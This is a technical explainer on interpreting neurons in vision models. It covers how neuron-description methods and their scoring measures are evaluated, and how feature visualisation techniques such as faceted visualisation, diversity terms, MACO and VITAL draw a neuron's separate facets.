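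Lad and colleagues also described what suppresses each neuron, which most tests on artificial networks leave out. These descriptions worked for 97.6% of the V4 neurons they tested (below the 5th percentile), but for only 56.6% in V1. They suggest that some of the simple visual properties V1 neurons respond to are hard to describe in words.

### Checking the measures themselves

Different papers use different scores, often without justifying the choice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 of them into one framework. Each score compares two lists with one entry per image: the neuron's activations, and labels showing where the concept is present. (They use "recall" and "precision" the other way round, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activation.)

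One example is a neuron that is active for pets. Six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron responds only to the dogs and the cat. If we judge a label by the share of the activating images it fits, "animal" scores as well as "pet". If we judge it by the share of the images it fits that activate the neuron, "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do either, and "pet" has the highest IoU.

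Two sanity checks generalise this. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the correct positive labels, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds random false positives until the number of positives doubles, as if the description were too broad. A good measure's score should drop in both cases. The table shows the percentage of real neurons for which the score dropped.

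| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top images that fit the description | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, with half the images taken from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation over all images | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A measure passed only if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, and also in simulations with ideal neurons. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures came from rare concepts. When nearly all images lack the concept and leave the neuron inactive, those images largely determine scores such as accuracy, and a few wrong labels barely change the result.

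Both of CoSy's measures fail the missing labels test, so a high CoSy score can't rule out a description that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that methods based on generated images tend to use such measures because the control photographs may also contain the concept, but are counted as if they didn't. Measures that are insensitive to missing labels still work despite this error, but for the same reason they can't detect a narrow description. The authors suggest using generated images to test whether the concept activates the neuron, and human ratings of the top images to test whether the neuron responds to anything else.

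### Asking people about more than the top images

Correlation passes both checks, but it needs a label for every image. Having three people check all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one concept would cost about $600. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Beyond Top Activations*) describes two ways to make this affordable.

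The first is to choose the images carefully. A random sample of 90 images would probably contain no spiders, so the researchers used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate where the concept appears. They favoured images where this estimate and the neuron's activation suggested a large effect on the correlation. They then gave less weight to images that were more likely to be chosen, to correct for the uneven sampling. This reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer images.

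The second deals with raters' mistakes, which made up about 13% of their answers. At that rate, if 50 of the 50,000 images show a spider, raters would wrongly report one in about 6,500 others. The researchers therefore combined the votes using Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability that the concept is present, either 1% for every image or SigLIP's own estimate. With SigLIP's estimate, they needed about a fifth as many ratings.

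The study covered 100 neurons in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. Five methods each supplied one label per neuron, for 1,000 neuron-label pairs. Two raters judged each of 90 images per pair, at a total cost of $720. The table gives the average correlation between label and activation.

| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, 1% prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
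|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear Explanations scored highest in every column. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat, but here it could use only one concept. The researchers think it did well because it fits a neuron's whole range of activations, whereas the other methods focus on the highest activations. CLIP-Dissect came second overall. INVERT, which did so well on CoSy's AUC, was near the bottom on average, as we would expect if the AUC had favoured it.

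With the 1% prior, the winning method's lead is fairly small compared with the standard errors, which are between 0.01 and 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng also created the top two methods. All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Rating errors probably explain some of this, but a single word leaves out most of what a typical neuron in these layers does.

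### Does labelled data give better labels?

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP-Dissect with two methods that use human annotations in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. They studied a layer of 64 neurons in a network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. Their own method, Concept Induction, takes the objects annotated in each image and uses formal logic to find a category that separates images that activate a neuron strongly from those that barely activate it. The categories come from a hierarchy of about two million, derived from Wikipedia. The other method gives GPT-4 the same kind of annotations and asks it what distinguishes the two groups of images.

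To test a label, they searched Google Images for it and accepted the label if at least 80% of the pictures activated the neuron. They then used held-out pictures to check that the neuron was more active for this label than for the others. After both checks, Concept Induction had 19 distinct labels, GPT-4 had 12 and CLIP-Dissect had 5. GPT-4 gave several neurons the same label, so it comes first if we count neurons instead, with 25 compared with 19 for Concept Induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect.

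The 80% rule tests only recall. One neuron passed for "cross_walk" because it was active for 165 of 186 pictures of crossings (88.7%), but it was also active for 28.9% of the pictures found with other labels. If one picture in a hundred showed a crossing, only about 3% of the pictures that activate this neuron would show one.

Dalal and colleagues also tested the layer as a whole by training a classifier on all 64 activations for each concept that a method had proposed. The linear classifiers averaged 91.5% accuracy for Concept Induction's concepts and 91.6% for CLIP-Dissect's. Many of CLIP-Dissect's concepts can therefore be detected from the whole layer's activations, even though the neuron it matched them with failed the earlier test.

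Labelled data doesn't always help, as INVERT's results in the crowdsourced study show. Methods based on Broden's labels did even worse in an earlier automatic comparison, probably because those labels don't include the animal species that matter in ImageNet models. Labels seem most useful when they cover what the network learned to recognise.

### Discarding weak labels

Not all of CLIP-Dissect's labels are reliable, and the paper suggests ignoring those with a similarity score below 0.16. Its user study found that roughly 20% to 30% of neurons have no simple description.

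Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, point out that the score depends on the probing images and the list of concepts, so a fixed cut-off doesn't work across settings. They studied four vision transformers and kept only the neurons that scored above their layer's average. These thresholds averaged 0.17 to 0.21, depending on the model, and left about 309 to 331 of the 768 neurons in each layer.

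This makes layers easy to compare, but it can't show how many neurons have a good label, because in most layers many neurons will be above the average even if every label is poor. A search needs an absolute standard, such as SemanticLens's comparison with an empty text.

### CLIP-like models judging CLIP-like labels

The test can be circular if the model that checks a label is similar to the one that proposed it. SigLIP was trained on the same kind of data as CLIP, so if both confuse two breeds of dog, a wrong label may pass the test.

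The crowdsourced study is exposed to this because SigLIP produced the winning method's labels, helped select the methods to include, guided the choice of images and supplied one of the priors. That prior can outweigh the raters' answers. If both raters say that a picture contains the concept, Bayes' rule with a 13% error rate gives a probability of 31% when the prior is 1%. When SigLIP's estimate is the prior, the probability is 99.8% if that estimate was 90%, but only 4% if it was 0.1%, the lowest value allowed.

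One reply is that Linear Explanations also won with the 1% prior, where the votes came from people alone. SigLIP's prior didn't clearly favour labels made by similar models either. Switching to it raised Linear Explanations' score by 18% on the ResNet-50 and 57% on the transformer, while INVERT, which uses no such model, gained 30% and 57%. However, SigLIP still helped choose the images. The weighting corrects for that on average, but with only 90 images, the sample could easily leave out a few images of spiders that SigLIP missed.

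CoSy is less exposed to this problem because, although its designers used CLIP to choose the wording of their image prompts, the score comes from the activations of the neuron under test. Tests on output neurons avoid the problem because the correct labels are known, and CLIP-Dissect does well on them. But it came last in Dalal and colleagues' test with Google Images, which used no CLIP-like judge. This evidence is limited, since they were testing their own method on one small layer, but it is a reason to want more tests without a CLIP-like judge.

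### Testing what the network does with the neuron

All these evaluations concern which images activate a neuron, so none would reveal that the invented neuron C has no effect on the classifier's answers. Oikarinen and colleagues limit their crowdsourced study to which inputs activate a neuron, and say that descriptions of a neuron's effect on the output will need different methods.

A causal test changes the neuron's activation and measures the effect on the output. For example, Goh and colleagues raised the activation of emotion neurons on a blank image, and Schwettmann and colleagues switched off neurons in GPT-J. To link the effect to a concept, the test should also show that it is larger for images of the concept than for other images, and that switching off random neurons from the same layer has a smaller effect. Even then, later layers can compensate for the change and hide the neuron's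 effect.

The most important test depends on how the search works. A neuron found by ranking with $W x_{\text{text}}$ still needs a check on which images activate it. CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens start from those images, so the causal role of a neuron they find remains to be tested.

### Scoring the search itself

A test that starts with a neuron and judges its label can't show whether a search missed a better neuron. For that, we need to know which neurons in the layer are correct answers to a query, and whether there are any. The closest of these evaluations is a second experiment in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. It took neurons with known concepts, such as a classifier's output neurons, scored every pairing of neuron and concept with each measure, and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation averaged 0.88,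 CoSy's version of the AUC 0.76 and the mean activation difference 0.70. The experiment compared measures, but the same design would work for comparing search methods.

Hidden layers are harder to test because nobody knows the correct matches in advance. But labels for a concept don't depend on the neuron, so researchers could use one fully labelled set of images to test all 2,560 neurons in RN50x4's last layer. At $600 per concept, a benchmark with 100 queries would cost about $60,000. Rating errors would still be a problem for rare concepts. Using ImageNet's existing class labels would avoid most of the cost, but only for queries that match its categories.

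## How does faceted feature visualisation draw each facet of a neuron separately?

Faceted feature visualisation draws one facet at a time by adding a term to the objective to steer the picture towards a theme, such as faces or text. The two earlier methods, starting from averaged images and rewarding differences between pictures, each solved part of the problem.

### Why one picture fails

Nguyen and colleagues examined the "grocery store" neuron, an output neuron of an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The usual objective does not specify which kind of grocery store to draw, so one area of the picture can start turning into apples while another turns into a shopfront. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this was why earlier methods produced mixtures of fragments that did not fit together.

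InceptionV1's neuron for dog heads in any pose is a milder case. Olah and colleagues say its synthesised picture has impossible geometry but is still informative about what the neuron responds to.

For other neurons, optimisation draws one facet and leaves out the rest. Goh and colleagues link the difference to mutual inhibition, in which the signals for two facets suppress each other. In a simplified example, suppose a neuron receives a signal $p$ for produce and a signal $s$ for storefronts. If its activation is $p + s$, raising either signal increases the activation, so optimisation raises both and the picture mixes the two facets.

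Now suppose the signals inhibit each other and the activation is $|p - s|$. The neuron still responds to either facet alone. If the initial noise gives $p = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$, raising $p$ increases the activation and raising $s$ reduces it. Each step then adds produce and removes storefront, until only produce is left.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out that feature visualisation was not designed to show several concepts at once. It changes the network by splitting a channel that responds to unrelated concepts into several channels, each of which activates for only one concept. The methods described here leave the network unchanged.

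### Starting from an average of similar images

Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 algorithm finds the facets in a set of real images, then starts a separate optimisation from each one. They knew of one earlier method that could separate facets, but it had shown only two per output neuron. Their algorithm has six steps.

1. Run each image in the set through the network and record the activations of a high layer. For an output neuron, the set is the roughly 1,300 training images in its category, and the record is the 4,096 activations of the layer just before the output.
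2. Reduce each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 by principal component analysis.
3. Arrange the images on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tends to place images with similar lists close together.
4. Divide the plane into $k$ clusters with k-means. This assigns every image to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average position of its images, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues used $k = 10$.
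5. For each cluster, average the 15 images closest to the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run ordinary feature visualisation from each average image instead of from noise.

Each cluster gets one picture, made with the same objective but a different starting image. Nguyen and colleagues also tried starting from single images and from averages of 50, 100 and 200 images, but averages of 15 worked best.

For the "grocery store" neuron, the algorithm produced separate pictures of rows of produce in different colours, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop. For the "movie theater" neuron, it drew the seats inside and the building's exterior by day and by night. The pictures for the "bow tie" neuron included a tie on a white background, people wearing one, and cats wearing one.

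Although the grocery store pictures were optimised to activate the grocery store neuron, the network was more confident that one showed a custard apple and another showed a fig than that they showed a grocery store. The training images for grocery stores include close-ups of fruit that could just as well belong to the fruit categories, which helps explain this result.

To find out why the starting image matters so much, Nguyen and colleagues blended two real images from different clusters in varying proportions and started the optimisation from each blend. The result was usually one facet or the other and rarely a hybrid, as we would expect from a neuron like $|p - s|$, where optimisation strengthens whichever signal starts out larger and suppresses the other.

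The optimisation redraws the main object and keeps mainly the colours and general layout of the starting image. A picture that starts from one ostrich on a grassy plain may end with several. The average image may help by supplying a colour scheme typical of the facet, or faint copies of the 15 images may survive in the average and the optimisation may recover some of them. The experiments did not settle which explanation is right.

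The algorithm also works on hidden neurons, which have no category of their own. For these neurons, the set is the 1,000 images (2% of the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set) that activate the neuron most, and the clustering uses activations from the neuron's own layer. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed, first in rotation and colour and later in the type of object. The published examples of hidden neurons were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the method works.

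*DUNE* (2026), a more recent method for separating a neuron's concepts, starts in a similar way, by collecting the places where the neuron is most active. Each place is one position in the grid of a convolutional network or one patch in a vision transformer. Several places can come from the same image, which helps when one part of a photograph contains a cat and another a car. Collecting more places brings in weaker activations and may reveal more concepts.

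### Where the starting image is not enough

Nothing in the 2016 objective keeps a picture on its facet after the first step. When Nguyen and colleagues started from stuffed or cut-open peppers, the optimisation drew whole peppers. They suggest that the neuron may not respond to stuffing, or that whole peppers are so common in the training images that the optimisation tends to produce them. The missing facet would be a correct result under the first explanation and a failure of the method under the second.

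The problem was even clearer for some hidden neurons. For one of them, starting images of a white photocopier and a truck both turned into something like a yellow dog. The researchers tried adding a penalty for moving away from the average image, measured by the activations of a high layer, but it didn't improve the results in their first experiments.

The clusters can also be wrong. One hidden neuron's picture seemed to combine a turtle and a scuba diver. Its top images included both, along with whales and sharks, so the neuron may respond to anything underwater. The clustering may instead have failed to separate the different kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues tried two other visualisation methods on such neurons and still could not tell which explanation was right.

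Finally, the researcher has to set the number of clusters, $k$, by hand. With ten clusters, a neuron gets ten pictures whether it has three facets or thirty. Nguyen and colleagues call finding the true number of facets an open question.

### Pushing several pictures apart

*Feature Visualization* describes the 2016 approach as having limited success and offers a simpler method. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimise several pictures of the same neuron together, adding a diversity term to the objective that favours pictures that differ from one another. This method needs no real images.

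To compare two pictures, they use a summary borrowed from style transfer, the technique that redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. For each picture, they record the activations in one layer. If $c_i(q)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at grid position $q$, the Gram matrix of the picture is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_q c_i(q)\,c_j(q).$$

An entry is large if channels $i$ and $j$ are strongly active at the same positions. The formula sums over all positions, so it ignores where in the picture this happens. Two pictures therefore don't count as different just because the same object appears on the left in one and on the right in the other.

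The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of pictures. Write out the Gram matrix of picture $a$ as one long vector, divide it by its length, and call the result $m_a$. The term is then

$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} m_a \cdot m_b.$$

Each dot product is the cosine similarity between the matrices of two pictures. Because of the minus sign, maximising the term makes the pictures less alike, while the usual objective keeps raising the neuron's activation for each of them.

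For example, suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for eyes, and the grid has only two positions. In the first picture, the fur channel has an activation of 2 at both positions and the eye channel is inactive, so the Gram matrix has 8 in the fur–fur entry and zeros elsewhere. In the second picture, the fur channel has an activation of 2 at one position and the eye channel has 2 at the other, so the Gram matrix has 4 in the fur–fur and eye–eye entries and zeros elsewhere. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.71. If the second picture also showed only fur, the similarity would be 1, so adding an eye improves the diversity term.

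The method corrected a wrong impression of one neuron in InceptionV1. Ordinary feature visualisation produced a picture with two eyes and edges that only curve downwards, which suggested that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curve upwards, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. Its dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

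In a higher layer, the method showed that one neuron responds to several kinds of ball. But the pictures did not clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls, because the diversity term rewards any difference, including unnatural ones. In the example with fur and eyes, adding an eye makes the pictures more diverse whether or not the neuron responds to eyes, as long as it does not lower the activation too much.

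The diversity term also gives the researcher no control over which facets appear. If four pictures of a CLIP neuron include no face, the neuron may not respond to faces, or the optimisation may have found four other ways to make the pictures differ. This makes it hard to compare neurons, for instance to see which facial expression each emotion neuron responds to.

### Steering a picture towards a chosen theme

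In faceted feature visualisation, the researcher chooses the facet and defines it with a set of example images. Goh and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps.

1. Collect images that share a theme, such as faces.
2. Run them through the lower layers of the network, along with generic natural images, and train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart from the activations. Roughly speaking, a positive weight in the probe marks an activation that is evidence for the theme, and a negative weight marks evidence against it.
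3. Optimise an image as usual, but maximise the neuron's activation plus a term that uses the probe's weights.

The full objective is

$$J(x) = f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\bigl(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\bigr).$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $x$ is the image, which is the only thing that changes during the optimisation.
- $g$ is the part of the network from the pixels up to the layer where the probe was trained, so $g(x)$ is the vector of that layer's activations.
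- $f$ is the rest of the calculation, from that layer up to the chosen neuron. Ordinary feature visualisation maximises $f(g(x))$ alone.
- $\nabla f(g(x))$ is the gradient of $f$. It has one entry for each lower-layer activation, which measures how fast the neuron's activation would rise if that lower-layer activation rose slightly.
- $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.
- $w$ is the vector of the probe's weights, and $w^{\top}$ followed by a vector means the dot product of the two.

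The formula leaves out regularisation, which the method still needs. It also leaves out the constant that a linear probe normally adds to its score, because a constant does not change which image is best.

The probe depends on the theme and the layer but not on the neuron, so six probes are enough to draw six facets for all 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4. Each combination of neuron and facet needs its own optimisation, which makes 15,360 in total.

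### Which facets, and from which images

OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, shows the pictures under seven labels: any, text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature. "Any" is presumably the ordinary picture without steering. Goh and colleagues also mention a pose facet and name the image sources for five of the facets.

| Facet | Source of the example images |
|---|---|
| Face | A mixture of FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age, and Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of portraits |
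| Architecture, indoor, nature | SUN397, a database of photographs of scenes |
| Pose | Bounding boxes from VOC2012, a dataset for locating objects in photographs |
| Text, logo | None named |

The themes suit CLIP because many of its neurons respond to a subject in several of these forms. They would suit other networks less well. InceptionV1, for example, has many neurons for animals, and none of these themes would separate a dog's face from its fur.

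A probe uses whatever distinguishes the two groups of images, which may include features the researcher did not mean to include in the theme. Portraits tend to have a head in the middle and a plain or blurred background. If the generic images don't, the probe may associate such backgrounds with faces, and the steering will then favour them too. The face collections also consist of photographs, so the face facet may not show well how a neuron responds to drawn faces.

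### How the gradient filters the theme

Goh and colleagues found that their objective gives pictures of far higher quality than simply maximising $f(g(x)) + w^{\top}g(x)$, which rewards anything that the probe associates with the theme. They believe this is because the gradient in their objective reduces the influence of lower-layer activations that do not contribute to the neuron.

For example, suppose the theme is text, the lower layer has three activations, and $f$ is linear, so its gradient is the same for every image. Suppose also that the neuron responds to letter shapes but not to the white background on which text often appears.

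| Lower-layer activation | $g$ | $\nabla f$ | $w$ | Simple term, $w \times g$ | Filtered term, $w \times g \times \nabla f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark strokes | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| White background | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Round letters | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 8 | 1.5 |

The simple term is 8, but 6 of that comes from the white background, which doesn't affect the neuron. The filtered term is 1.5, all of it from activations that do affect the neuron.

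The optimisation follows the slope of the objective, which is how much the objective increases when an activation rises by one unit. With the simple term, the increase is $\nabla f + w$, which is 1.5 for strokes, 2 for the background and 1.5 for letters. The fastest way to raise the objective is therefore to make the picture whiter, even though this does not increase the neuron's activation. With the filtered term, the increases are 1.5 for strokes, 0 for the background and 1 for letters, so the background no longer affects the result.

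There is a general rule behind these numbers. Write $h$ for $g(x)$, and treat the gradient as fixed for the moment. The slope of the full objective with respect to each lower-layer activation is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_i} = (1 + w_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}.$$

Faceted feature visualisation takes the direction that ordinary feature visualisation would follow and rescales each component. Activations typical of the theme count for more, and those with negative weights count for less. If a weight is below $-1$, that component reverses and the optimisation removes the corresponding pattern, even though it activates the neuron. The method can therefore suppress one facet in order to draw another.

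The rule also covers activations that inhibit the neuron. Suppose the white background had a gradient of $-0.5$ instead of 0. The simple term would still add background, because the slope would be $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$. The filtered term would give a slope of $3 \times (-0.5) = -1.5$, so the optimisation would remove the background even though it is typical of the theme.

### The link with attribution

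The product $g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))$ is a standard way to estimate how much each lower-layer activation contributes to a neuron. If we set activation $h_i$ to zero, the neuron's activation falls by approximately $h_i \times \partial f / \partial h_i$. This is called a first-order attribution because it assumes the slope stays the same as $h_i$ goes to zero. In the example, $f$ is linear, so the estimates are exact. The three attributions are 2, 0 and 0.5, which add up to the neuron's activation of 2.5.

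Researchers use the same approximation to find which parts of a network matter. Activation patching replaces one activation at a time and measures the effect on the output, which takes many runs of the network. *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit for studying image and video models, describes attribution patching as a faster alternative based on gradients. It is faster because a single gradient calculation estimates the effect of replacing each activation.

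We can therefore read the second term of $J$, the filtered term, as measuring whether the things in the picture that activate the neuron belong to the theme. The simple term measures only whether the picture contains the theme. For a dog neuron, a picture of a white page with a dog in the corner could score well on the simple term but not on the filtered term.

Goh and colleagues made the same change to the diversity term, and they report that quality improved dramatically when they compared pictures by their attributions instead of their lower-layer activations. This makes sense given the stray eyes in earlier pictures. If a neuron ignores eyes, the attribution for eyes is zero, so adding one no longer makes two pictures count as different. *VITAL* (2025), a later visualisation method, also tries to restrict the picture to relevant information.

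### Does the gradient count as fixed?

The gradient $\nabla f$ can change as the picture changes. At each step, a program can either treat it as a fixed set of numbers or also take into account how it would change. The second option adds a term to the slope:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_i} = (1 + w_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i} + \sum_j w_j h_j\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}.$$

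Goh and colleagues do not say in their article which option they used. Readers can check OpenAI's *clip-featurevis* (2021), the code the company released to reproduce some of the article's diagrams.

The choice should make almost no difference for the neurons in their catalogue. Between a lower layer and the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, the network only computes weighted sums and averages, adds constants, and sets negative values to zero, so the function $f$ is piecewise linear. Within each piece the slope is constant, so the second derivatives and the extra term are both zero. The exceptions are the joins between pieces, where a value switches between zero and positive.

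This argument does not apply to vision transformers. They multiply activations by attention weights that depend on the activations, so the second derivatives are generally not zero. Anyone who adapts the objective to such a network has to choose between the two versions, which may produce different pictures.

### What a facet picture can miss

The researcher chooses which facets to look for, so any facet left off the list can stay hidden. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats and to the fronts of cars. OpenAI's list of themes includes neither animals nor vehicles, so the facet pictures might never separate the two. The 2016 algorithm could find both without anyone suspecting them, as long as both appear among the images that activate the neuron most. It would therefore make sense to look at the dataset examples first, then collect images for any theme missing from the standard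 list.

Faceted feature visualisation isn't zero-shot, because each new facet needs a set of example images and a new probe, whereas the text search needs only a sentence for a new concept. However, a facet can be easier to show than to describe, such as a style of logo.

Because the gradient describes the neuron only at the current picture, the filter can also suppress a real facet. In the earlier example of a neuron with activation $|p - s|$, the gradient for $s$ is $-1$ when the picture starts with more produce than storefront. If storefronts are the chosen theme and the probe gives $s$ a weight of 2, the slope for $s$ is $3 \times (-1) = -3$, so the optimisation removes the storefront it should be drawing. The simple term would have given a slope of $-1 + 2 = 1$ and added storefront. Real neurons are more complicated, and some positions in the noise will probably favour each facet. Still,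 a failed facet picture is weak evidence that the neuron does not respond to the theme, and starting from an average of theme images, as in 2016, might help.

The opposite error is also possible, because the optimisation produces a picture for every neuron and every theme. It maximises the sum of the neuron's activation and the theme term, so a picture can score highly even if its activation is low. For example, a picture with an activation of 4 and a theme term of 8 scores 12, which is higher than the 10 scored by a picture with an activation of 10 and a theme term of 0. A neuron that barely responds to faces may therefore still get a face picture.

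How often this happens depends partly on the size of the probe's weights. If we double the weights and the probe's constant, the probe classifies every image as before, but the theme term in $J$ doubles. With very small weights, the method becomes ordinary feature visualisation, and with large ones, the theme term dominates $J$. The published formula has no separate factor to set this balance.

To check for a weak facet, the researcher can report the neuron's activation for each finished picture, without the theme term, and compare it with the activations for the ordinary picture and for the dataset examples. The researcher can also run real images of the theme through the network. If the face picture activates the neuron strongly but hundreds of face photographs do not, the picture may show an unusual kind of face, or a pattern that only looks like a face to people.

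Goh and colleagues judged how well the method works by looking at the pictures, and they give no scores comparing the filtered term with the simple one. Their overview of neurons uses whichever picture, ordinary or faceted, illustrates each neuron best. That is reasonable for a guided tour, but readers cannot tell from it how often a facet picture is unclear or misleading. Their explanation of why the filter helps is plausible, and the arithmetic supports it, but they present it as a belief and did not test it separately.

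They also had trouble getting feature visualisation to work at all on the largest CLIP models, and could not explain why.

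## How are facets drawn in larger networks and vision transformers today?

The trouble Goh and colleagues had with the largest CLIP models is common in large networks. Ordinary feature visualisation tends to fill the picture with fine-grained noise or many copies of one pattern. Steering the picture towards a theme doesn't help much if the result is unrecognisable. Newer methods use statistics of real photographs to keep the picture looking natural. One of them, VITAL, can also draw a separate picture for each concept a neuron responds to.

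### Why larger networks give worse pictures

Any image can be described as a sum of waves. The Fourier transform gives each wave's magnitude, which is its strength, and its phase, which is the position of its crests. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, which carry broad shapes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore optimised the waves instead of the pixels and boosted the low frequencies.

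In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) suggest that this boost stops working in very deep networks. They used the older method to draw the output neurons of a vision transformer for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, then averaged the pictures' frequency spectra. The pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Pictures from older networks such as VGG did not have this problem. The measurement confirms the excess high frequencies, but not that the boost's failure causes them.

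Repetition has a simpler cause. The usual objective adds up a neuron's activations over all positions, so a second dog's ear can raise the total about as much as the first. The objective doesn't account for how rarely real photographs contain ten ears. Network size isn't the only factor, since Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, got clusters of repeated ladybirds even from MobileNet, which has only about 4.2 million parameters.

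### Vision transformers in 2022 and MACO in 2023

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that drawing the neurons in a vision transformer's MLPs gave recognisable pictures, while drawing the keys, queries and values of its attention layers gave mostly noise. In the model they used most, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, but a key, query or value has only 768 numbers. They suspect that each of these numbers has to represent several unrelated features.

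Ghiasi and colleagues also drew neurons from CLIP's vision transformers. For one neuron, the picture shows what look like skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activate it most include bloody weapons and zombies. For another, the picture shows a disco ball, and the photographs include boomboxes, a record player and a performer. These neurons seem to respond to death and to music, and a single picture leaves out most of what activates them. Drawing each facet separately would have helped, but Ghiasi and colleagues did not do this.

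MACO, the method that Fel and colleagues proposed, deals with the noise directly. It fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over a set of natural images, $r$, and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ stands for random cropping and added noise. The high frequencies can't dominate the image because the optimisation can't strengthen them. Fixing the magnitudes should do little harm, since people recognise objects mainly from the phases.

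In a study with 174 people, MACO's pictures helped participants predict what activates output neurons, while the older method's pictures didn't help significantly more than showing no pictures. But matching the frequency magnitudes of natural images doesn't prevent a picture from having ten ears, and MACO's pictures of modern networks still contain many repeated patterns. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a faithful picture of a spurious feature might need frequencies that natural images lack.

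### How VITAL matches a picture to real images

*VITAL* looks for a picture whose activations in the lower layers are distributed like those of real images, called reference images, rather than one that maximises the neuron's activation. For an output neuron, the reference images are 50 random training photographs from its category. For an inner neuron, VITAL cuts training images into patches and keeps the 50 that activate the neuron most, each from a different photograph.

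The matching treats each channel separately. Suppose the channel's grid has $P$ positions. Sort the generated picture's activations from lowest to highest, and call the $k$-th one $z_{(k)}$. Sort the activations of each reference image in the same way, and average the $k$-th values over all the reference images to get $\bar r_{(k)}$. The sort-matching loss for the channel is

$$L = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\bigl(z_{(k)} - \bar r_{(k)}\bigr)^2.$$

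VITAL averages this over the channels of a layer, sums the results over four or five layers, and adds small penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. The optimisation then changes the pixels to minimise the total.

Suppose a channel responds to ears and has four positions. Two reference images have sorted activations of (0, 0, 2, 6) and (0, 0, 2, 8), which average to (0, 0, 2, 7). The unfinished picture has (1, 4, 5, 6), so the loss is (1 + 16 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 6.75. To reduce it, the optimisation raises the 6 towards 7, lowers the 5 towards 2, and lowers the 4 and the 1 towards 0, which leaves one clear ear. Activation maximisation would have pushed up all four.

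Sorting ignores positions, so the ear can be anywhere in the picture. Each channel is also sorted separately, so nothing in this layer keeps the ear in the right place relative to the eyes. Higher layers, whose channels respond to larger parts of an object, can restore some of this structure, but not always all of it. VITAL's failures include a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure, and it also has difficulty with complex scenes, such as an ambulance.

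### Weighting by relevance

Reference images can share things that don't affect the neuron. If most of the patches that activate a neuron for beaks also contain grass, matching all the activations would draw the grass too. For inner neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each lower-layer activation by its relevance to the neuron before matching. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the neuron's activation and divides it, layer by layer, among the inputs that produced it. In one published example, where the target neuron responds to ears, one lower-layer channel is active on the ears and another on the background, but only the ear channel is relevant to the target.

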